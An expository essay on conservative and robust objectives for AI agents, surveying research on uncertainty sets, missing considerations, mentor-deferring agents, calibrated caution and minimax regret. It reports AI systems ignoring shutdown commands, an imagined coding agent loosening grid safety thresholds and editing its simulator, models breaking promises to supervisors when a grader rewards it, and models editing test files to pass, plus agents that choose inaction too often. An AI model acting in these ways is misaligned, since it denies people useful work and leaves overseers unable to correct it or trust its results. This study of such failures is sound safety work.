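An objective can give the wrong weight to something it lists, or it can leave something out. Suppose an AI agent runs a firm. Each project is worth 1,000 points and takes 10,000 steps, so finishing projects earns 0.1 points per step. Money has no value in itself, but the developers mistakenly award 0.2 points for every step the agent keeps its cash. The agent then scores more by hoarding cash forever than by finishing projects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a problem of this kind and proves that even a slight reward for something that is only a means can cause severe misalignment.

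An uncertainty set corrects this error. If the developers allow any reward between 0 and 0.2 for holding cash, hoarding has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent finishes projects instead. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) recommends covering every intermediate trade-off between the listed features. For example, an assistant that doesn't know how a traveller weighs cost against time should consider every weighting that could make one of the flights the best choice, and ask before booking.

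A range of weights does not help with a consideration that the objective omits. Suppose the agent divides 100 staff hours between sales, customer support and data security, but the objective mentions only sales and support. An hour of security work then adds nothing to the score under any weights in the set, so the robust plan includes none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give exact conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective without limit makes the true value arbitrarily low. They also show that people can get better results by updating the objective over time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, suggest the same remedy. They accept that developers can usually patch a failure once they find it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

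A missing consideration can also make a system ignore corrections. The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) infers people's preferences from their orders, but disobeys even the first order if no preference in its set would make that order the best one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a system with the wrong family of reward functions may ignore a command to shut down. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) offers a partial remedy by making a robot learn less from a correction that fits none of the listed considerations. The robot then learns fewer wrong lessons, but it still doesn't find out which consideration is missing.

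*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that does not need a list of considerations. The agent starts with a very broad class of world-models, which predict observations and rewards. It keeps the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, and maximizes the worst-case reward over them. For any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of every backup, the class contains a model that matches the true one except that rewards drop to zero forever after the event. Past data cannot rule out this model, so if β is high enough, it stays in the set and the agent avoids the event, although nobody described the event as bad. If every action has a worst-case value of zero, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, chooses instead.

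The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%, so the agent must guard against a very large number of unlikely models.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose a simpler agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out considering a reward of −L possible. If it assigns a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to a permanent drop to −L, its expected value is at most −1 and a mentor takes over. With L = 999, this probability is 0.2%. They prove that the agent's own optimization never triggers an event before a mentor does if L is at least a constant times 2ᴷ, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the event, so each additional bit doubles the required L. The main term in their bound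 on the agent's shortfall relative to its best mentor grows like L² and shrinks like T^(−1/3) over T steps. Doubling L can therefore take 64 times as many steps to reach the same bound.

These results are the best formal support for treating conservative objectives as a safety margin. Both agents eventually do about as well as their mentors while deferring to them less and less often. But the guarantees hold only if the true environment is in the class of models and the mentors are safe.

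### Choosing the size of the set

The paint workshop can weigh its resin 100 times to see how much the amount it needs varies. Developers cannot measure the true objective this way. They can collect human judgements, but only of the cases that people look at. Cohen and Hutter raise a similar objection to robust MDPs, whose uncertainty sets depend on roughly correct transition probabilities in every state. To learn these probabilities, an agent would have to observe the failures that the robust policy is meant to avoid.

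Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to optimize it safely:

bits ≥ D(v, v₀) / p

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and v₀ is roughly the value that results from optimizing an arbitrary objective. D is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and v₀. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any one outcome. The objective must identify about 1/p acceptable outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable.

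With v = 0.5 and v₀ = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. A human comparison of two outcomes provides at most one bit, so developers need at least 2.3 million comparisons if p is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if it is one in a billion. Marklund and colleagues expect developers to need far more information, millions or billions of terabytes, because specifying a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes. But the bound counts only the information needed to single out an acceptable outcome, so it becomes that large only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare or p is far smaller. The theorem also assumes that developers fix the objective in advance and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extension allows for groups of outcomes known to have equal value.

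The same paper also supports the trade. Its theorem shows that, for any limit on how much information an objective can contain, an agent optimizing some objective within that limit, at some limited strength, does better than an agent with no information. The theorem does not give developers a way to find that strength.

Data can set the level of caution when people can observe the harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an agent choose the action with the highest U − λΔ. U is the agent's own score, and Δ measures how much the ratings of several overseers differ between this action and a safe default. After each action, someone records a loss ℓ, for example 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and the system updates the penalty weight:

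new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The constant η sets the step size, and α is the target rate of harm. Adding up these changes over T steps gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

If λ is high enough, the agent always takes the default. If the default is harmless, λ cannot keep rising, so the average loss ends up at or below α whatever situations arise. Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.1, λ starts at zero, and the agent always takes the default when λ is above 2. The harm rate is then at most 7.1% after 1,000 steps and 5.2% after 10,000. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the harm rates closely matched the targets, even when weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned.

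This method calibrates caution without a model of the true objective. However, it responds only after harm has happened, and it misses harm that nobody notices. A 5% limit is useful for bad code that a developer can reverse, but not for a disaster that must not happen even once.

### Errors that respond to the optimizer

In some operations research problems, the uncertainty depends on the decision, unlike the strength of a steel bar, which does not depend on how an optimizer chose the design. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) mentions a scheduling model in which the range of possible finishing times moves with a job's starting time. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) tests models in which the planner can reduce individual errors or the total error budget. In such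 models the planner knows how the uncertainty set depends on the decision, but the problem can still become much harder. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2016) proves that a robust linear program becomes NP-complete if linear inequalities describe the set and their limits depend linearly on the decision.

For a learned reward, developers usually don't know this relationship. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of finding none of them. Best-of-50,000 sampling with the same reward model generates about five, and will probably select one if their scores are high enough.

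An agent may also change how its performance is measured. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns rewards for few outages and good results in a simulator. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend on its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise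 a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In a separate comparison of coding style across 14 tests, the later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely. When the documents described a conflict between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, the results changed much less over training.

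A valid worst-case guarantee holds for any policy, whatever makes that policy score well, but it covers only the behaviour that the reward functions evaluate. If a model behaves honestly only when its grader rewards honesty, its behaviour under a grader is weak evidence of how it behaves without one. Højmark and colleagues' evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and they did not test robust objectives. The evidence shows that the premise can fail, but not how often.

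### Computing the worst case

With a short list of reward functions and a small MDP, it is easy to compute the policy with the best worst-case value. A policy's value under each function is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so maximizing the lowest value is a linear program. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers closed, bounded and convex sets of reward functions as a special case of a broader robust problem.

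Approximations can fail if a small sample of reward functions has to represent a large set. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoided lava, a terrain its designer had forgotten, more reliably when it took the worst sampled reward separately at every step than when it used one reward function for the whole route. Choosing separately at every step is more cautious, much like using a rectangular set. It probably worked better because no single sampled function had to penalize every dangerous terrain.

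The sets that best handle missing considerations are the hardest to compute with. Cohen and Hutter's agent is intractable in general, and no algorithm can compute Ebtekar and Cohen's agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks can approximate it, but the proofs do not cover such approximations.

### A safe action to fall back on

A chatbot can decline to answer and a coding agent can leave a program unchanged, but a system steering a car at high speed cannot safely do nothing. A mentor can help, and in Ebtekar and Cohen's method the mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognize every dangerous one. But the agent's earlier actions may have left the mentor without a good option. The agent might also have built a successor that lacks the safeguard, and the mentor may be unable to stop it.

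Even a safe fallback becomes a problem if the system chooses it too often. Suppose an AI agent can rewrite a company's database software, patch it or do nothing. Its developers first consider two possible reward functions, one that mainly values speed and one that mainly values reliability. They later add a third because the rewrite and the patch would both delete some old records.

| Action | Speed | Reliability | Old records | Worst of first two | Worst of all three |
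|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 10 | 2 | −8 | 2 | −8 |
| Patch | 6 | 5 | −1 | **5** | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The agent patches the software when it has two reward functions but does nothing when a third is added. Doing nothing forgoes 5 or 6 points if one of the original functions is correct and avoids a loss of 1 point if the new one is. The agent would make the same choice if patching lost only 0.01 points under the new function. Adding a reward function can never raise an action's worst-case value, so if inaction always counts as zero, it will still have the best worst-case value however many functions the developers add.

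The dilemma behind the first premise is that a small set of objectives may leave out the true one, while a set large enough to include it may rule out every useful action. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Similarly, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent may be unable to do anything that requires more skill than its mentors have.

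### Zero points and worst-case regret

The agent's inaction also depends on the zero point of each reward function. Suppose the developers add 10 points to every entry in the "old records" column because the company's existing records are worth something. The entries become 2, 9 and 10. The third function still ranks the actions in the same order, but patching now has a worst-case value of 5 and doing nothing has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent goes back to patching the software.

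The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* describes the general problem. If every reward function gives the same action a value of zero, that action is chosen unless another is better under every function. In the database example, setting the value of either patching or rewriting to zero in each column makes that option the best choice.

Reward models have this problem because human comparisons determine only differences between scores. Suppose one model gives two answers scores of 2 and 3, and another gives them 14 and 13. The first model gives the lowest score for both answers, so the second has no influence. Developers need a common reference point, such as the score of a standard answer. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors compared three reference points for their robot: its starting state, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of the total reward available. Average training behaviour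 worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Worst-case regret, an action's largest regret under any of the reward functions, doesn't depend on the zero points. The next table gives the regrets for the database example.

| Action | Speed | Reliability | Old records | Worst of first two | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0 | 3 | 8 | **3** | 8 |
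| Patch | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | **4** |
| Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the agent rewrites the software if it considers two reward functions and patches it if it considers three. It no longer chooses to do nothing, because regret counts missed benefits as well as harm. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses this criterion for uncertain rewards. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) note in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that researchers proposed it to find robust policies that are not overly conservative.

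Regret still depends on the scale of each reward function. If the developers multiply the "old records" column by 20, the worst-case regret is 20 for patching and 10 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. The developers must therefore decide how much speed a lost record is worth. In operations research, money often provides a common scale.

Regret also allows the agent to delete records to gain speed. If no benefit could justify that loss, worst-case value with inaction scored as zero is the better criterion. Regret can be harder to compute too. Minimizing worst-case regret over a short list of reward functions is again a linear program, but *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that the problem is intractable in general.

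### Narrow tasks with checkable outcomes

The premises are much easier to satisfy when people can check the result. Suppose an AI system rewrites a program to make it faster, and the new version must produce the same output as the old one.

| Premise | Does it hold for this task? |
|---|---|
| True objective in the set | Yes, if only speed and correct output matter |
| Size of the set from data | Yes, developers can count errors on fresh inputs |
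| Errors do not respond | Only if the system cannot exploit or change the tests |
| Computable worst case | Yes, for a short list of speed and error measures |
| Acceptable fallback | Yes, developers can keep the old program |
| Comparable units | Yes, if developers can put a price on delays and errors |

The premise about errors that respond to the optimizer needs the most care. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that the research organization Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing automatic tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Developers can prevent this particular trick by keeping the tests where the model cannot change them and by checking the finished program on inputs not used in training or selection.

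Even then, the checks protect only what they measure. If the faster program also sends customer data to an outside server, it can still pass every test of speed and output. The tests leave out privacy, and a larger safety margin on speed or accuracy would not protect it.
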